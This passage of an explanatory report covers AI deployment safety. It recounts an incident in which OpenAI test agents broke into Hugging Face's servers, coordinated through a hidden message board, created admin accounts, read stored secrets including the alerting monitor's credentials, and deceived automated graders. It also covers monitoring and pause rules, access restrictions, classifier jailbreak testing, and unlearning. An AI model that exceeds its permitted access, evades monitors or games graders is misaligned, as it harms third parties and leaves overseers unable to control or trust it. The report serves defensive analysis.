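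The July 5 response repaired the service but did not change the models. One team had seen the message board in May, and the on-call staff had seen it in June, but the leaders handling the incident did not know about it. They treated the event as a security failure and chose fixes that would have made sense against a human intruder whose access they had just removed. But the intruders were agents that OpenAI was about to restart with the same unsolved tasks.

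OpenAI also saw the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security issue at first, and only later as a case of models using unacceptable means to finish hard tasks. A security team looks for the weakness and closes it. But if the model is the problem, the company also has to stop the model, or at least keep it away from the tasks that set off the behaviour.

OpenAI concedes in its technical report that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is stronger than that. To prevent the breach, OpenAI would have had to recognize that the models were the danger, and repairing the service faster would not have been enough.

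### How Hugging Face stopped the attack

Hugging Face could not switch off the models, and at first did not know what they were. It could only protect its own systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday, July 16, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", so between July 13 and 16. It published a technical post-mortem, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. According to an IT company's summary, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after the security team had cut network access. Together, the two accounts put the detection on July 13.

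According to OpenAI's log, an agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on July 11, and the last action of the attack came about 46 hours later. Hugging Face reacted before OpenAI did, even though it had less access than OpenAI, which controlled the models and their logs. OpenAI's alert came on July 19, eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access on July 8. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI, because the attack on Hugging Face was much noisier than the activity that came before it.

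Several layers of Hugging Face's security software produced signals, noze writes, but the system did not raise their priority, and no one put them together while the attack was under way. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI's three alerts also came on weekends (Saturday, June 27, and Sundays, July 5 and July 19), when a company depends heavily on its on-call staff and the instructions it has given them.

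The companies did not make the connection when they were first in contact. On July 17, after reading the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later it contacted Hugging Face again, to ask it to revoke credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them because its attacker had stolen them. It had also found an OpenAI server name and the outside storage account that OpenAI was examining. Neither company could identify the attacker until they combined their evidence.

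### From the alert to the lock

The July 19 alert came from agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. If its agents had not attacked its internal systems, the company might have taken longer to discover its part in the break-in.

The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords. Constantin points out that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. Agents also took control of the machine running the service they had broken into. Three minutes before the shutdown began, they solved the hacking challenge they were being tested on. Responding within an afternoon is fast for a company handling an ambiguous alert on a Sunday, but slow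 against agents that had spread across Hugging Face's servers in less than 13 hours.

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages. By the end of that day, OpenAI had connected the two investigations and blocked ExploitGym. It did not finish locking the weights until July 23, or halt training and use of the main model and its derivatives until July 25. The checkpoint discovered on July 29 belonged to the same family and had seen little use. Its late discovery suggests that OpenAI did not have a complete list of its model versions and where they were running. A company needs such a list before an incident so that it can lock every version.

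OpenAI locked the weights 58 days after the first signs in late May, and 54 of those days passed before the July 19 alert that led to a full response. On-call staff had let another alert pass 22 days earlier. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI took about a day to make the link to Hugging Face, four days to lock the weights, six to stop all training and ten to find the last checkpoint.

These figures support part of the case for relying on developers. OpenAI acted quickly once it recognized the danger, and nobody else could have locked the weights or halted the training. But its access to the models did not help it recognize the danger sooner. Its staff saw the warning signs twice before the July outage and had most of the facts in June. They had no rule for what to do with those facts and no reliable way to pass them to the people in charge.

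### New alarm and pause rules

Before the incident, OpenAI's security tools monitored networks and accounts in the research environment, but its chain-of-thought monitoring focused mostly on internal coding. In chain-of-thought monitoring, an automated system checks a model's actions and the reasoning it writes out as it works for signs of deception, cheating, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. Since the incident, OpenAI has extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models, and it aims to cover every job in which a model has access to tools.

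When the monitor finds something worrying, the system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes. The most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. Teams have 30 minutes from that page to show the alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the page, and tools that can halt every run of a given test or type of agent across the company.

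On June 27, the responders could let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new pause rule, they would have had to show that the alert was false, which they could not have done because their own investigation had confirmed the activity. On July 19, if OpenAI had treated the 12:03 alert as severe and used the full hour for notice and checking, the pause would have come at 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43.

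Both examples assume that the system would have graded the alerts as severe. An alert about network scanning or unusual account activity might not have qualified, and OpenAI was still developing its severity levels when it published the report. The planned triggers do include attempts to get past boundaries and unauthorized coordination between agents, which would cover the message board. If OpenAI sets the triggers too low, staff will often pause harmless experiments and may start to clear alerts too readily.

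OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system, notify affected companies and approve a restart, and which teams must take part. This deals more directly with what went wrong on July 5 and 7. The leaders handling the outage had the authority to shut the service down but did not have the May team's observations or understand what the June responders had seen. Bringing alignment researchers into the response would make someone more likely to ask why the agents were talking to each other.

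Some precautions would reduce the need for a pause. After the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym runs with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, which encourage a model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell to less than one percent of the baseline. These protections are far less disruptive than restricting access to a model, but they may not fully replace restrictions, because some tests have to run without them.

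OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents' written reasoning, which a monitoring system could read, was often explicit, even about attempts to deceive the automated graders. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident closely and using what it learned to improve its detection of this type of behaviour. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch, especially if a future model is less open in its reasoning. An earlier alert would also have helped only if the people who received it had stopped the test. OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

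## Limiting who can use the model

Shutting down a model disrupts the work of customers who use it, so a developer usually looks for a smaller step first. In their 2023 framework, O'Brien and colleagues sorted these steps, which they call deployment corrections, into five groups: limits on particular users, on how often people use the model, on its features, and on its uses, and shutdown. A company can combine them. For example, it might let outside auditors fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data) while everyone else gets the ordinary version. O'Brien and colleagues give few figures for speed, but a restriction that only requires changing a setting should take effect within minutes, while one that needs new software or retraining will probably take days or longer.

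### From one banned user to a full shutdown

Banning a user suits misuse by a person the developer can identify, such as someone designing a pathogen with the model's help. A ban works immediately and harms almost nobody else, but the person can easily get around it by opening another account, and it does not take back answers the model has already given. If the person uses the model through another company's app, the developer may be able to identify only the app. Developers would need identity checks and data-sharing agreements to find such users.

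An allowlist restricts access to users the company has approved. It is useful when there are too many dangerous users to ban, or when the company can't tell them apart from ordinary customers. The company can switch to an allowlist quickly if it already has one. Otherwise it has to vet people first, and in the meantime many innocent users lose access, including some who need the dangerous capability for defence.

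Rate limits cap how many requests a user can send, how many commands the model can send to other software, or how many people and applications can use the model. They help against dangers that depend on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation or agents that attack many targets in parallel, but are nearly useless when a single answer is enough to cause the harm. A company can impose a rate limit quickly because it only has to change a setting. The businesses that run the most automated work on the model lose the most.

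Limiting features is useful when the danger comes from one function. If customers are fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, the developer can withdraw fine-tuning without restricting other features. It can also shorten the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), reset long sessions, filter answers, or stop the model from setting itself new tasks. Turning off a feature is faster than building a new filter, and a filter built in haste can block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many people who defend computer systems were facing high refusal rates across frontier models.

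A developer can also forbid particular uses, such as in self-driving cars, where a failure could injure people. It can cut the model off from web browsing and other tools, or offer narrower versions trained for one job. A ban takes effect as soon as the company announces it, but enforcing it requires knowing what customers do with the model. Training a narrower version takes time. A ban also disrupts the work of customers in the forbidden field, who may be the least able to cope with an interruption.

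Shutdown is for dangers that the company can't tie to particular users, features or uses. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between withdrawing a model from the market, cutting power to the hardware it runs on, destroying the model, and refusing to bring it back without an independent review. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model secretly takes over other customers' requests to gain computing power. Strange answers begin at 1 a.m., and a preset rule cuts off all but essential users once complaints pass 3% of responses. By 5 a.m. the security team concludes that someone has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without asking anyone. The team learns only afterwards that the model was responsible. If only senior executives could have ordered the shutdown, the company would have lost hours or waited for a diagnosis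 it didn't need.

Withdrawal can also be quick in practice if the developer has an earlier version to return to. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28 because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Returning to the earlier version took about a day. The case did not involve dangerous capabilities, however, and OpenAI had little reason to hesitate because few customers can have come to depend on a three-day-old update.

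A larger withdrawal followed an order from the US government in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. The company announced the same day that it was disabling two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all its customers. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off Americans as well to be sure of complying, probably because it couldn't reliably tell which of its hundreds of millions of users were foreign nationals.

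### Customers who depend on the model

Suddenly withdrawing a model can itself be dangerous if, for example, an emergency service or a power company relies on it. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write a fallback into their contracts with such customers. The customer might stay on an allowlist, go back to an earlier model, switch to software without AI, or hand the work to people.

All of these measures can fail. Attackers may break into the accounts on the allowlist. In another of the invented cases, a company removes access for everyone, including its most trusted customers, because the attackers have a model good enough at hacking to break into those customers' accounts. An earlier model used as a fallback may have the same fault, and people can take over only if the customer still employs enough of them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that for some uses, such as decisions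 to launch nuclear weapons, it may be safer to limit the role of AI from the start than to rely on a fallback.

Contracts can also push a company to restore a model too early. Many service agreements promise that a product will be available for a minimum share of the time, or set deadlines for fixing faults. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies, and refunds agreed in advance so that the cost of a restriction isn't a surprise. During an outage, they want developers to contact the customers with the most at stake first and individual subscribers later.

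Anthropic's other models stayed available during the June withdrawal, so customers could return to one of those. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which must have made this easier. A company that had spent a year building on it would have found it harder to switch.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview before release instead of correcting it afterwards. It used an allowlist to give only a small group of organizations access, and its terms limited their use of the model to cybersecurity.

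Anthropic had worried about Mythos Preview since training. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model describes a 24-hour review, the company's first such review, to check that the model would not damage internal systems before staff used it widely. Staff began using an early version on February 24. In testing, the model combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine without human help. Anthropic announced on April 7 that it would not release the model generally, although its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required that decision.

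The announcement came six weeks after the first internal use. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks by April 7, so Anthropic didn't spend that time only deliberating.

The twelve launch partners in the program, Project Glasswing, were Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Over 40 other organizations got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

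It made sense to start with large technology companies, because a repair to an operating system protects everyone who installs it. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group included few organizations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. On June 2 the company invited about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries and required each to meet its security standards before getting access. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

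Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, but it had still reached only about 200 organizations, or at best one in a thousand.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Fable 5 went to the public and redirects risky requests to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 went to organizations that already had Mythos Preview and has some of the safeguards removed. Anthropic priced both at less than half of what it had charged for Mythos Preview.

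| Date (2026) | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| February 24 | Mythos Preview, early version | Anthropic staff |
| April 7 | Mythos Preview | Launch partners and over 40 further organizations |
| June 2 | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organizations, after security checks |
| June 9 | Fable 5 | The public |
| June 9 | Mythos 5 | Existing users of Mythos Preview |
| June 12 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No customers |
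| Late June | Mythos 5 | Organizations that the US government had approved |
| July 1 | Fable 5 | The public again |
| October 6 | Mythos 5.1 | Security professionals who qualify for a new three-tier program |

General release came nine weeks after Anthropic had decided against it. Only a week before the release, the company wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer yet had safeguards robust enough to allow one. Anthropic must have been close to finishing Fable 5's safeguards by then. It is hard to tell from its public statements whether another week's work made them robust enough or the company accepted weaker safeguards than it had said were needed. It made the safeguards strict at first, accepting that they would block some legitimate security work.

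### OpenAI's trusted access

Trusted access means giving a capability only to vetted users. OpenAI began its trusted access program for cybersecurity on February 5, 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026), two months before Anthropic announced Glasswing. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the company as shifting from restricting what its models can do toward checking who uses them.

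Anthropic looked for organizations whose software would expose the most people if attackers broke into it, while OpenAI asked whether an applicant was a real defender. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promises objective criteria, such as identity checks, that it can increasingly automate. OpenAI could give access more freely because its general models were already on sale with safeguards. Its vetted users mostly got fewer refusals, whereas members of Anthropic's Glasswing got a model that nobody else could buy.

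By May the program had three levels: the ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group that tests its own or its clients' systems. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the levels with two requests. In the first, a user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to check that a repair has worked. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses, but a verified defender gets the code. In the second, a user asks the model to run that exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refuses this even for most verified defenders, but GPT-5.5-Cyber does it.

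A security tester with permission to attack the site and a criminal without it could word the second request identically, so the model can't reliably distinguish them by the request. At this level, protection depends mostly on OpenAI knowing its users and watching what they do. OpenAI therefore limits access for customers who want it to keep no record of their requests and for those who reach the model through other companies' platforms. Since June 1, it has also required individuals with the most permissive access to use phishing-resistant logins.

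GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly differed from the ordinary model in refusing fewer requests, and OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable. In August, OpenAI offered two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for finding and testing exploits. It also trained the model in the Red tier, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to be better at those tasks.

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic extended Mythos 5's cybersecurity capabilities to more defenders through security companies and offered open-source developers $35 million in credits. In October it moved Glasswing's members into one tier of a program that security professionals can apply to join. The program is available on all paid plans but not the free one, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification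 Program* (2026).

### Choosing the defenders

When a company chooses who gets the best defensive tools, it gives the recipients an advantage over their competitors. Security firms compete for the same customers, and a firm with Mythos Preview could advertise that it had found flaws its rivals missed. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

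OpenAI's criteria partly address the conflict of interest. Applicants know what they have to prove, and small firms have a better chance than if the company picked partners by hand. But OpenAI still writes the criteria and keeps its most permissive models for a smaller group. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually run large cybersecurity projects of this kind. That would address the conflict more directly, but the body would have to vet applicants quickly and would depend on developers for the models. Governments have also begun to influence who gets access. Mythos 5 came back in June only for organizations that the US government had approved, and Washington asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

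Organizations without access may have lost less than they feared. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) quotes Phil Venables, formerly Google Cloud's security chief, who advised companies to search their systems with the cheaper models they already had. The security company AISLE found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. AISLE has an interest in showing that expertise matters more than access to one model. Its main example, curl, is also unusual because the maintainers had already checked the code with several AI tools, which left less to find.

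Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, written for AISLE, reports that small models with published weights reproduced much of the analysis of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because explaining a flaw that someone has already located is much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code. Still, a defender who can't get the newest model can look for flaws in other ways, and probably loses more by waiting for access than by starting with an older model.

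### Marketing and the independent tests

Saying that a product is too dangerous to sell can also advertise it. Anthropic both built and tested the model, and Mint notes that the company stands to gain from a reputation for having the most powerful system. Anthropic would also charge participants five times the price of its previous model once their credits ran out. An earlier case gives another reason for doubt. In 2019 OpenAI declared its language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it later that year. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's research director at the time.

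Mint thought the warning was worth taking seriously, partly because Google joined the project despite competing with Anthropic. Google's participation is decent evidence that the model was useful, but weaker evidence that general release would have been dangerous, since a company might join just to protect its own software.

Outside tests are more informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos Preview expert-level hacking challenges that no model could complete before April 2025, and it solved 73% of them. It also attempted "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.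 The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the result is weak evidence about the risk to well-protected companies, but small, poorly defended ones had good reason to worry.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits. It found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (plausible range 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). These ranges overlap, but Anthropic's own tests also showed a large improvement in writing exploits.

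The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 large organizations, counts of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI points out that the program also sharply increased spending on the search, and that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In its view, Mythos Preview's clearer advantages for defenders were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious.

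Mythos Preview improved most at developing exploits, which attackers need. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and other models could already help them with that. A general release without strong safeguards would therefore probably have helped attackers more than defenders, at least at first. Anthropic may well have profited from the publicity when it restricted the model, but judging by the evidence outsiders have since produced, the restriction was justified.

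### Leaks and rivals

On April 7, the allowlist's first day, a handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the group used that person's access and guessed the model's location with the help of information that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. The group still had access when the press reported the breach two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through an outside vendor's systems.

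The group reportedly used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks, so the known harm was small. That was due to luck or the group's own choice, not the restriction. The group didn't need a password from any approved organization, so stronger customer logins would not have stopped it. Vetting customers doesn't help if a contractor can reach the same model. A developer also has to check everyone who works on the system and watch for use that doesn't match any approved project.

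A leaked account is much less serious than leaked weights. The company can close the account as soon as it notices, and until then it can log what the intruders ask. Restricted access also leaves fewer accounts to watch. This is an argument for starting with 50 organizations rather than thousands of individuals, even though doing so excludes more defenders.

Rivals were also catching up, and OpenAI matched one of Mythos Preview's remarkable results within weeks of its announcement. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released with safeguards in late April, completed the simulated attack "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts in AISI's tests, as many as the first version of Mythos Preview that the institute tested. Anthropic kept a lead, because by then a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and had also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

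On June 2, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without safeguards. OpenAI held back its own Astra model in August because of its hacking abilities, which extended the delay before attackers could get such a model. The delay ends when any developer with a comparable model does not restrict it. Mint described open-source developers, particularly in China, as less focused on safety than OpenAI or Google.

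## Changing what the model will do

Restricting access keeps a dangerous model from attackers, but also from nearly everyone who would use it well. To offer it more widely, a developer has to change how the model responds to dangerous requests. There are six main ways to do this.

| Method | Time to deploy | Who can do it | How lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | Hours, plus testing | Developer, host or customer | Until someone drops the instructions or gets around them |
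| Classifier on requests and answers | Weeks for a new version | Whoever handles the traffic; some types need the weights | While all traffic passes through it, with regular updates |
| Hand-off to a weaker model | A day or two if a classifier is ready | Whoever runs the service and has both models | Until the weaker model is dangerous too |
| Training to refuse | Days to weeks | Holder of the weights; to some extent, customers who can fine-tune | Stays in the weights, but later training can undo it |
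| Removing the knowledge | Days to weeks | Holder of the weights | Usually fails under later training |
| Filtering training data | Months | Whoever trains the next model | Until someone teaches the model the missing material |

The times for instructions, refusal training and removal are rough estimates. The times for classifiers and the hand-off come from Anthropic's Fable 5. The last time listed is based on O'Brien and colleagues, who note that developing a new base model takes months.

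The first four methods hide a capability, while the last two aim to remove it. An ordinary user may not notice the difference, but it matters if someone steals the weights, because the instructions and classifiers stay on the developer's servers. For example, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have identical weights, and only the safeguards around Fable 5 make it safer for the public, so anyone who stole its weights would have Mythos 5.

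### Instructions and refusal training

The quickest way to change a model's behavior is to add a few sentences to its system prompt, the instructions it receives before each conversation. Customers who build products on a model usually write their own system prompt, so they can do this too. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic found that the underlying model was too willing to give specific guidance on illegal drugs when users framed their requests as harm reduction. It changed the default system prompt so that the model would decline to give doses and drug combinations but still offer information that could save a life in the moment. This significantly improved the model's behavior in tests on Anthropic's own app.

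The new instructions had no effect for customers who use the model without Anthropic's system prompt. On a set of harmful requests in seven languages, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time without a system prompt and 98.5% of the time in the app. It also refused 0.49% of sensitive but harmless requests in the app, compared with 0.01% without a system prompt.

Refusal training means training the model further on examples in which it declines. This changes the model's weights, so it affects every customer. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on the same requests without classifiers or a system prompt, it responded harmlessly 97.1% of the time, so training probably accounts for most of the resistance to plain requests. Training does much less against someone who keeps trying. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to steer a model through short hacking tasks in conversations of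 up to 400 turns, going back or starting again whenever it was blocked. Claude Opus 4.6, which had no classifiers to block such requests, completed most of the tasks.

A developer can use instructions first and training later. Anthropic used new instructions to correct most of the weaknesses it found in conversations about suicide and self-harm, and planned to deal with them in the training of later models.

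### Classifiers and the hand-off

Fable 5 has two layers of classifier for hacking requests. The first, a probe, screens all traffic by running a small calculation on the numbers inside the model as it works. If the result looks suspicious, the system passes the exchange to the second, a separate language model trained to recognize misuse, and combines the two results. A host or customer can put the second kind of classifier in front of someone else's model, but only whoever runs the weights can use a probe.

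When the system blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead, and the user sees a notice. A harmless user who trips the classifier still gets an answer, though a somewhat weaker one, so Anthropic can tolerate a classifier that flags too much. The hand-off also gives an attacker little new, because Opus 4.8 was already on sale. This works only while the weaker model lacks the dangerous capability. By August, Fable 5 was handing biology requests to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic has to check the weaker model again with each such upgrade.

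These safeguards took months to build, and they allowed Anthropic to release a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, which it had withheld in April. In the month before launch, the company moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of people working on the problem, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Anthropic saved some time by making the classifiers too broad. They covered hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competitor. The classifiers also had an unusually wide safety margin, meaning the range of requests that are blocked even though they are probably harmless. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after launch, the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to the weaker model.

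Anthropic put the share of sessions with any hand-off below 5%. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions wrongly blocked is smaller. The rate also varies widely between users. Someone writing ordinary business software might never see a hand-off, while a biologist could hardly avoid one.

On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Its staff had spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the classifier blocks, with advice from outside experts, then retrained it on new examples and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology hand-offs to the weaker model in testing. Users could now ask about laboratory results and symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still handed off. Anthropic estimates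 that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Starting with a broad classifier and narrowing it later is a reasonable choice for a company in a hurry, though most of the burden falls on biologists.

Anthropic also tried a hidden safeguard that would make the model's answers worse when a request looked like work on building a frontier model. Willison (2026), in *10th June 2026*, quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and thought it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions like this. Critics objected that researchers could no longer trust their tests of the model. By the evening after the launch, Anthropic had announced that it would instead openly hand these requests to Opus 4.8. In an apology that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic explained that users can probe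 a visible safeguard, so it takes longer to make robust and blocks more harmless requests. A hidden safeguard is faster to build, but customers can't tell whether a bad answer comes from the safeguard or is a mistake.

### How well deployed classifiers work

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of this technology added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, all at Anthropic, compared four later designs by paying people to extract answers to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a workaround as serious if it drew out answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

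| Design | Serious workarounds per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Running cost (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on request and answer | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One check on the answer together with the request | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| The same check in two stages, cheap then strong | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe, then a strong classifier | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

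The reduction in compute is the most convincing result. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed. In one example from the paper, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Assuming the design in the first row added about a quarter to the compute needed to run the model, as the original classifiers did, the design in the last row adds about 1%.

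Testers found 13 serious workarounds for the first design, then two, five and one for the next three. With so few workarounds, the differences in robustness are less certain, and the last three designs may be about equally strong. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a whole class of dangerous requests, in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final design. Experts outside the paid program did find some for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The workarounds also made the model perform worse, so an attacker who gets past the classifier may still get a poor answer. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74% to 49% with one workaround and to 32% with another.

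Fable 5's hacking classifiers use the same two-stage design. Anthropic's automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of its tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their normal safeguards. In an exploit-writing test where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so a long task can get some way before the system stops it.

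People did better than the automated attacker. AISI's testers got the model to answer single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they got it to carry out several steps of an attack in a row, though not reliably a whole attack. In a public competition, about 100,000 attempts produced two successes, both on simpler tasks. The entrants were attacking Opus 4.8, which had similar safeguards, rather than Fable 5. They also couldn't automate their attacks or go back a step after being blocked, both of which a real attacker might do.

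Anthropic expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. It aims to make workarounds take enough time and resources that it can catch attackers before they operate on a large scale. How well they work therefore depends on the company's monitoring and how quickly it repairs the safeguards.

### A billion requests a day

Monitoring is hard because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and one in a million is dangerous, or 1,000 in total. A classifier that catches 95% of them raises 950 true alarms and misses 50. If it also flags 0.1% of harmless requests, it raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

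A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a slower, more careful classifier looks only at the flagged requests, confirms 95% of the dangerous ones and clears 99% of the harmless ones. About 900 true alarms and 10,000 false ones remain, so about one alarm in twelve is true. The second classifier can be expensive to run because it sees only a thousandth of the traffic.

This calculation assumes that the two classifiers make different mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same textbook question, the second check won't correct the error. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than two separate classifiers did, which is a good reason to combine a probe with a classifier. Their first stage has a much lower bar for flagging requests than the one in the example. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system refuses 0.05%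 of all traffic. Out of a billion requests, that would be 55 million second checks and 500,000 refusals. If only 1,000 of the billion were dangerous, nearly all of those refusals would be mistakes.

An account's history narrows the search further. Suppose the billion requests come from 10 million users who send 100 each. With 10,000 false alarms left after the second check, a harmless user has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one on a given day. If false alarms occurred at random, only about five harmless users would cause two or more that day, while someone who sent ten dangerous requests would almost certainly set off several alarms.

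False alarms aren't random, though. A vaccine researcher may set off the classifier every day for the same innocent reason, and a careful attacker can spread requests over many accounts. Repeated alarms are therefore a good reason for a person to review an account, but not for an automatic ban. A service this large may be able to tolerate half a million mistaken hand-offs a day, but not that many mistaken bans.

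A company can search a customer's past requests only if it keeps records of them. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data retention for business customers, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. It has since relaxed the rule. *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system that will store the data in infrastructure the customer controls. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention, so Anthropic presumably has less of their history to search.

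### Removing the knowledge

Unlearning is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. If it worked, a developer would not have to catch each dangerous request. Researchers train a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while keeping its other abilities, then test whether its answers on that subject are better than guesses. A model with a low score no longer gives the correct answers, but it may still have the knowledge. To check, researchers train the model a little more and see whether the correct answers return.

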